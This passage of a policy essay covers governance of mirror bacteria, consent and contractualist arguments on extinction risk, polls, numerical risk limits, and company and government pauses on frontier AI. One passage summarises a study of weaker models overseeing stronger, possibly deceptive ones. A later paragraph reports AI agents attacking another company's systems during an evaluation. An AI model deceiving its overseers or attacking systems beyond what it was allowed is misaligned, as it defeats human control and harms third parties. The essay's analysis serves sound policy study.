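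The hardest component to classify is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome in a test tube might produce long mirror proteins that chemists struggle to make, without a living organism. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell, and WHO reports that some scientists consider it a red line. Adamala and colleagues do not name the ribosome among the components they would prohibit. Banning mirror ribosomes could make the safer substitutes for mirror bacteria worse and so weaken the argument that relies on them, but allowing them would bring mirror bacteria closer.

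### What public bodies have done

The response so far consists mostly of advice. The British meeting called for international agreement to monitor research on self-replicating mirror cells, but its notes are not government policy. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It proposes a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can build such an organism. WHO's document followed in February 2026 and points governments to WHO's existing framework for overseeing dangerous research. On a panel in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines over a sweeping set of rules.

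The American research institute RAND proposed a plan for the United States, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It recommends openness and early cooperation with China, because working only with allies could start the competition the plan is meant to prevent. It also warns against waiting to see how the technology develops, since by the time someone first succeeds it might be too late for containment. In November 2026 RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for officials new to the subject.

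These documents are not fully independent confirmation of the danger. WHO relies heavily on the *Science* article. Two of that article's authors, Greg Winter and Yizhi Cai, attended the British meeting, and a third, Matthew Nicotra, helped write RAND's guide. The documents' agreement shows that the warning has persuaded institutions, but the evidence about how a mirror bacterium would behave has changed little since 2024.

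### Why the case could be made so early

People alive today would give up far less by forgoing mirror bacteria than by forgoing superintelligence. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and no patient is waiting for a treatment that only these bacteria could provide. Yudkowsky and Soares also proposed safer substitutes for the medical benefits of superintelligence, but people who are dying now may reasonably doubt that the substitutes would arrive in time.

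Few laboratories could attempt the work, and it would need large investments and several major advances. Funders can therefore do much to prevent it by declining to pay for it. Stanford University (2024), which had four researchers among the co-authors, stressed when the article came out that mirror organisms were not imminent. The delay also gives researchers time to improve the chemical methods before anyone has to depend on them.

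Voluntary restraint still might not be enough. RAND's plan notes that someone might go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their safeguards or believe they could control a mirror organism as a weapon. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, from October 2026, therefore calls for limits on research and for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Such rules are easier to agree on now than they would be after a company had spent half a billion dollars on a mirror cell and its investors wanted to believe it was safe.

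## Consent and risk limits in AI policy

Governments can still restrict mirror bacteria before any company depends on them, but companies already depend on AI. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and the companies that sell them are building more capable systems, which some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. A standard for acceptable risk would have to apply to firms that are already taking the risk, and specify whose consent they need and how much risk is too much.

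### Who could agree to the risk

A surgeon normally needs the patient's informed consent, which the patient may refuse. In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that this model does not work for projects that affect many people together. Giving everyone affected a veto would let one person stop the project, and hardly anyone could build a railway or a power station. If people have no veto, Hansson would not call the result informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", a phrase Häggström quotes.

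The risk of extinction makes the dilemma worse. A person who objects to a dam can sometimes move away, and the builder can compensate her. Nobody can move away from a technology that might kill everyone, so a person can opt out only by stopping it for everyone. But a patient who hopes that AI will cure her can't opt out of a ban either. Requiring unanimous consent therefore favours the status quo, even though nobody consented to its dangers.

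Hansson also objected that informed consent focuses on whether people accept a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. This is a good objection to many gamble tests. Someone asked whether she would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a cure for ageing can only say yes or no, and can't ask whether a slower programme or a narrower medical system would do nearly as well.

Häggström accepts that medical consent is a poor model for AI, but he thinks companies still need democratic consent from the public. His reasons go beyond extinction, since he expects the companies' plans to cause havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society even if they succeed. He thinks legitimate consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he sees neither condition being met at present.

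Even such elections would not show that most of the world consents, because only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote in them. A worldwide vote would be better, but no institution exists to hold one, and if 60% of people agreed, the other 3.2 billion would still face the risk without having accepted it. Democracies often expose minorities to risks they voted against, such as those from nuclear power. People tolerate this partly because the losing side can try to reverse the decision at the next election. Extinction could not be reversed, so the case for letting a bare majority decide is weaker than usual.

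In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a similar complaint about researchers who study existential risk. They argued that the field's most influential work relies on moral views that few people hold, including the belief that humanity should aim for the highest possible level of technology. Under Nick Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this definition could describe a permanent ban on superintelligence as a catastrophe comparable to extinction, though most people would probably disagree. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study public opinion, separate the analysis of dangers from the ethics of extinction, and use public deliberation when recommending policy, but they do not claim that an unpopular moral view must be false.

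### What each person could reasonably reject

Some philosophers look for a substitute for actual consent. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right only if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject for reasons of her own. Contractualists compare individual complaints without adding them together. For example, they would save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a headache.

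The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one permanently paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death |
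| 3 | 999,000 children recover fully, and 1,000 children whose identities are known die |

On the *ex post* approach, contractualists consider the losses people actually suffer. Under Vaccine 2, someone will almost certainly die because the vaccine fails to save her, and her complaint will be stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg. This approach therefore favours Vaccine 1 over the other two.

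Frick prefers the *ex ante* approach, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8. For each child, Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so a doctor treating any one child alone would choose Vaccine 2. Whatever happens, she can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's interest. She could not say this to the families of the 1,000 identified children under Vaccine 3, so Frick ranks it last.

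Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong boxes, where flying glass will leave each hostage with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, killing the person in the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62, while injuring the others gives each about 9.52. On Frick's view, you should then let the villain kill. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

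In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. This approach has some appeal for AI, since living under a threat of extinction may be a burden even if the disaster never comes.

The dispute between the two approaches matters less for extinction than for vaccines. With Vaccine 2, each child will very likely live, but at least one will almost certainly die. With an extinction gamble, everyone lives or everyone dies, so the chance that someone dies equals each person's chance of dying. If *ex post* contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that the disaster happens, they reach the same verdict as Frick. Otherwise they must forbid any act with even a minute chance of killing someone, which again leads to paralysis.

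Both versions have a more serious problem here. Return to the cure for most disease that has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Suppose one patient will die today without it and would gain 40 years, and a healthy child has 80 years left and would gain nothing. The patient's claim to the cure is worth 40(1 − *x*) years, and the child's complaint against it is worth 80*x* years. The two are equal when

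$$40(1 - x) = 80x, \quad \text{or} \quad x = \frac{1}{3}$$

At any lower risk the patient has the stronger claim. Because contractualists do not add complaints together, her claim would still be stronger if she were the only sick person on Earth and 8 billion healthy people stood to gain nothing. A contractualist could avoid this conclusion by holding that people have a stronger complaint against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to save them. But the argument would then depend mostly on that distinction, and comparing prospects would not be enough to justify the gamble. The theory also gives no weight to lives that extinction would prevent from starting, because people who never exist have no complaints.

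### A prohibition that depends on public support

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the plan has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

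The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Frank Wilczek, who had reassured readers about the Brookhaven collider in 1999, also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

Requiring both conditions is sensible because public enthusiasm would not make a dangerous system safe, and scientists have no special authority to accept a danger on everyone's behalf. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense". That description is fair if the conditions can be met, though for companies that had to stop in the meantime, the effect would be much the same as a moratorium.

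However, the statement does not specify which public must agree or how large a majority counts as strong. It also does not set the limit on acceptable risk that its first condition needs. Scientists might agree that superintelligence carries a 0.1% risk of extinction and still disagree about whether that is safe.

At the same time, the campaign released a poll of Americans in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support a claim that strong, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or wanted only modest rules. The 64% figure is better evidence that the public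 buy-in is missing.

Polls about specific trade-offs, such as the Australian survey described earlier, are more useful. Four in five respondents supported a ten-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and Noetel reports that even a delay of 50 years had majority support. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the ten-year delay would prevent

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times (0.05 - 0.005) = 360 \text{ million expected deaths}$$

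About 620 million people would die of other causes during those ten years. So the delay would lose more lives than it saved only if AI would have prevented more than 58% of those deaths. Bostrom's patient might believe AI would do this, but the survey suggests that most Australians either do not believe it or do not think it decisive.

Still, people can hold these opinions without acting on them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some may have used "likely" loosely, or thought that voting would make no difference. Either way, candidates have little reason to fight an election over AI, so Häggström's condition for democratic consent is still far from met.

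In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The question covered risks of every kind, so the results don't show what chance of extinction people would accept.

### Numerical limits

In September 2026 several researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI might kill humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described this as a "non-zero chance" and quoted one of them, Jacob Coxon: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." A regulator needs an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. "Non-zero" is too vague to serve as that estimate, since one in a trillion is also more than zero.

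Russell has suggested a limit in talks and interviews, a risk of extinction of roughly 1 in 100 million a year. He starts from nuclear power, where operators have to show that a meltdown is very unlikely, and argues that the standard for extinction should be much stricter. Among 8 billion people his figure allows

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-8} = 80 \text{ expected deaths a year}$$

This is about half the number who die in commercial aviation, so it fits the Australians' wish for AI to be as safe as flying. It is also ten million times looser than the limit Adrian Kent derived for colliders.

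The limits for nuclear plants do not give one obvious limit for extinction risk. The American regulator uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Neither is a limit on deaths, and the core damage at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly. Other safety standards do set limits by the number of deaths, and the table applies four of them to the whole population. The first three rows keep the expected number of deaths the same, counting an accident that kills "50 or more" as killing exactly 50.

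| Existing standard | Yearly limit | Equivalent limit for 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British guideline for major industrial accidents, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| British nuclear sites, 100 or more deaths, upper level | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>-13</sup> |
| British nuclear sites, 100 or more deaths, target level | 1 in 10 million | 10<sup>-15</sup> |
| Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in a billion | 2 × 10<sup>-23</sup> |

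The Dutch figure is so much lower because the guideline builds in risk aversion, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Extending this rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit that nobody could ever show a technology had met. The guideline was designed for chemical plants, so extending it to extinction is only an arithmetic exercise. All four standards also apply to single sites. A country with a thousand such sites accepts up to a thousand times the risk in total, so a fair comparison with the whole AI industry would loosen the limits by the same factor. Russell's figure would still be more lenient than any of them.

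A limit must also cover the combined risk of all releases. As Häggström warned, a risk that seems tolerable for one release becomes very large over a few dozen. If the limit for all companies together is 10<sup>-8</sup> a year and they release 100 advanced models that year, each model can add a risk of only 10<sup>-10</sup> on average. Someone would have to divide this allowance among the companies, much as governments divide pollution permits.

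The disagreement among forecasters matters less under a strict limit. A 0.38% chance of extinction from AI this century, the lowest of the forecasts discussed earlier, is about 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> a year, or some 5,000 times Russell's limit. The forecasts Noetel cites, which put the risk of catastrophe at between 2% and 12% by 2100, exceed it by more. If the limit were 1% for the century, whether AI met it would depend on which forecast was used.

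It would be very hard to show that a system met Russell's limit. If a system has a yearly chance *p* of disaster, the chance that it runs for *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 10<sup>-8</sup> from experience alone, we would need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-8}} = 300 \text{ million years}$$

Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a rare accident without long operating experience by estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100 years, and each of two independent safety systems fails one time in 100, the fault will occur and both systems will fail about once in a million years. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled backup power at several reactors. Commercial reactors have had five severe core meltdowns in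 roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the American benchmark, although many of those years involved old designs.

AI developers have no comparable failure rates to combine, and a capable system might defeat several safeguards at once. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tried to supply a small part of such a calculation. They had language models play games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one that may be trying to deceive it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from every eleven games. When the supervisor was rated 400 points lower, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only about 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding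 hidden flaws in code.

Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends with humans losing control. His own estimate is above 90%. He named the constant after the physicist Compton, whose famous risk limit was probably an anecdote. Tegmark's constant estimates the risk but does not set a limit on it. His estimate also extrapolates a long way from the games, which involve today's models and artificial tasks, and failing to detect a deceptive system does not necessarily mean losing control of the planet to it. But the proposal would make companies state their assumptions, which critics could then attack, as Kent attacked the collider reports.

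### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered whether developers should use risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as a cap on how far an AI system may raise the probability of an attack that causes a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold is an ability that a system must not have without extra safeguards, such as being able to give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon.

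Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds, because people care about a capability only if it leads to harm. But evaluators can test a capability, while any estimate of the resulting risk depends on who would misuse the system, how well the safeguards work and much else. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to say how much risk the public should bear.

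Companies have adopted the second half of this advice more than the first. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers loss of control among other large-scale risks. Companies that sign the safety chapter must define levels of risk, justify which levels they consider acceptable, and leave a margin for error. They must define those levels at least partly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. The code sets no maximum probability of extinction, so each company proposes its own standard.

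No leading developer appears to have published such a maximum either. According to Häggström, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated models from Low to Critical in four areas and used the highest rating as the overall one. Later versions changed the areas but kept the approach. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Elon Musk's xAI set some numerical criteria in 2025, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited requests about dangerous biology, but that criterion measures a model's behaviour in a test, not the chance of a catastrophe.

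OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and it restricted access to the strongest of them. That rating means the model could do serious damage, but nobody can tell from it whether the remaining risk of extinction is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Capability thresholds can still help a company decide when to add protection. But a company that then judges its safeguards good enough has accepted some level of risk without having to state what that level is.

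### Why refusing the gamble does not settle the policy

Even if nearly everyone agreed that a 1% risk of extinction was too high, a government would still have to find out whether the risk exceeds 1% and then choose a measure that lowers it. Refusing the bet in a gamble test removes the danger, but if one company refuses to build an advanced AI system, its competitors may build it anyway.

Bostrom's models of superintelligence assume that someone can choose its launch date. In reality nobody controls the date, and he lists over a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He discusses this problem under the heading "theory of second best", a term from economics for the idea that when an ideal arrangement is out of reach, moving closer to one part of it can make the overall result worse.

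During a pause, dangerous work might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or into military programmes if the pause exempts national security. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If computing power doubled every year during a five-year pause, the first developer to resume could use 32 times as much as before, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between.

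Other dangers on the list are political. An early pause might seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept a later one. Poor regulation might add paperwork without reducing the risk. People might stop listening to warnings if a predicted disaster did not happen. Some campaigners could turn to violence. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance powers that a government could abuse.

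Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. A pause could go on forever even if nobody procrastinates. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them by then.

These are reasonable warnings, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Some could not happen together, since a pause that everyone evades will not also become a permanent worldwide ban. Others also apply to racing ahead, which can bring military competition and concentrate power. He admits that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funds for safety research. The warnings are a reason to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that continuing is safer.

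Bostrom distinguishes between several kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A moratorium by one government could last longer but might push the work into the military. An international prohibition could prevent that, but with a greater risk of becoming permanent or oppressive. He also mentions a more limited option, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

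### Whether coordination can change the options

Companies that justify going ahead because their rivals will do so anyway treat those rivals' behaviour as fixed. But each company is also one of the rivals that the others cite. If each can hold back on condition that the others do too, they may have a better option than any of them has alone.

Suppose, for example, that two companies each value human survival at 100 and the whole AI market at 6. If both continue, they share the market equally and the risk of extinction is 10%. If only one continues, it takes the whole market and the risk is 9%. If both pause to do safety work, the risk falls to 4% and they share the market equally later, at a cost of 1 each. Each company's expected value when both pause is 0.96 × (100 + 3 − 1) ≈ 97.9. The table gives one company's expected value in each case.

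| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 97.9 | 91.0 |
| Company continues | 96.5 | 92.7 |

A company that expects its rival to continue does better by continuing too (92.7) than by pausing (91.0). If it expects the rival to pause, it does better by pausing. Both continuing and both pausing are therefore stable, and both companies prefer to pause together, so they mainly need reliable evidence of what the other is doing. But if the market were worth 12 instead of 6, continuing alone would be worth 101.9 to a company and pausing together only 100.8. Each company would then be tempted to break an agreement to pause, and they would need penalties as well as trust.

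Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits the bottom right of the table. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing only with such a lead is close to the pause that Bostrom finds attractive. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a promise that applies only to a company well ahead may never take effect. The change also shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary limit once competition makes it harder to keep.

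Seven months later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued for coordination in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to outside evaluators, a step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. In the example, evaluators could supply the evidence each company needs about the other, but not the penalties. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also need protection from antitrust law.

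Not every company agreed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Other companies have also paused without an agreement, which gives him some support. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, following further incidents. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But these pauses were short or followed specific failures, and companies have their own interest in containing systems that break into other people's computers. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for years because of an estimated 1% risk.

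Governments could impose the penalties that companies can't impose on one another, but by early October 2026 the American government had not done so. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for the firms to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, and Trump vowed at about the same time never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help each side learn what the other is doing, but a joint suspension of training would require inspections, which go much further.
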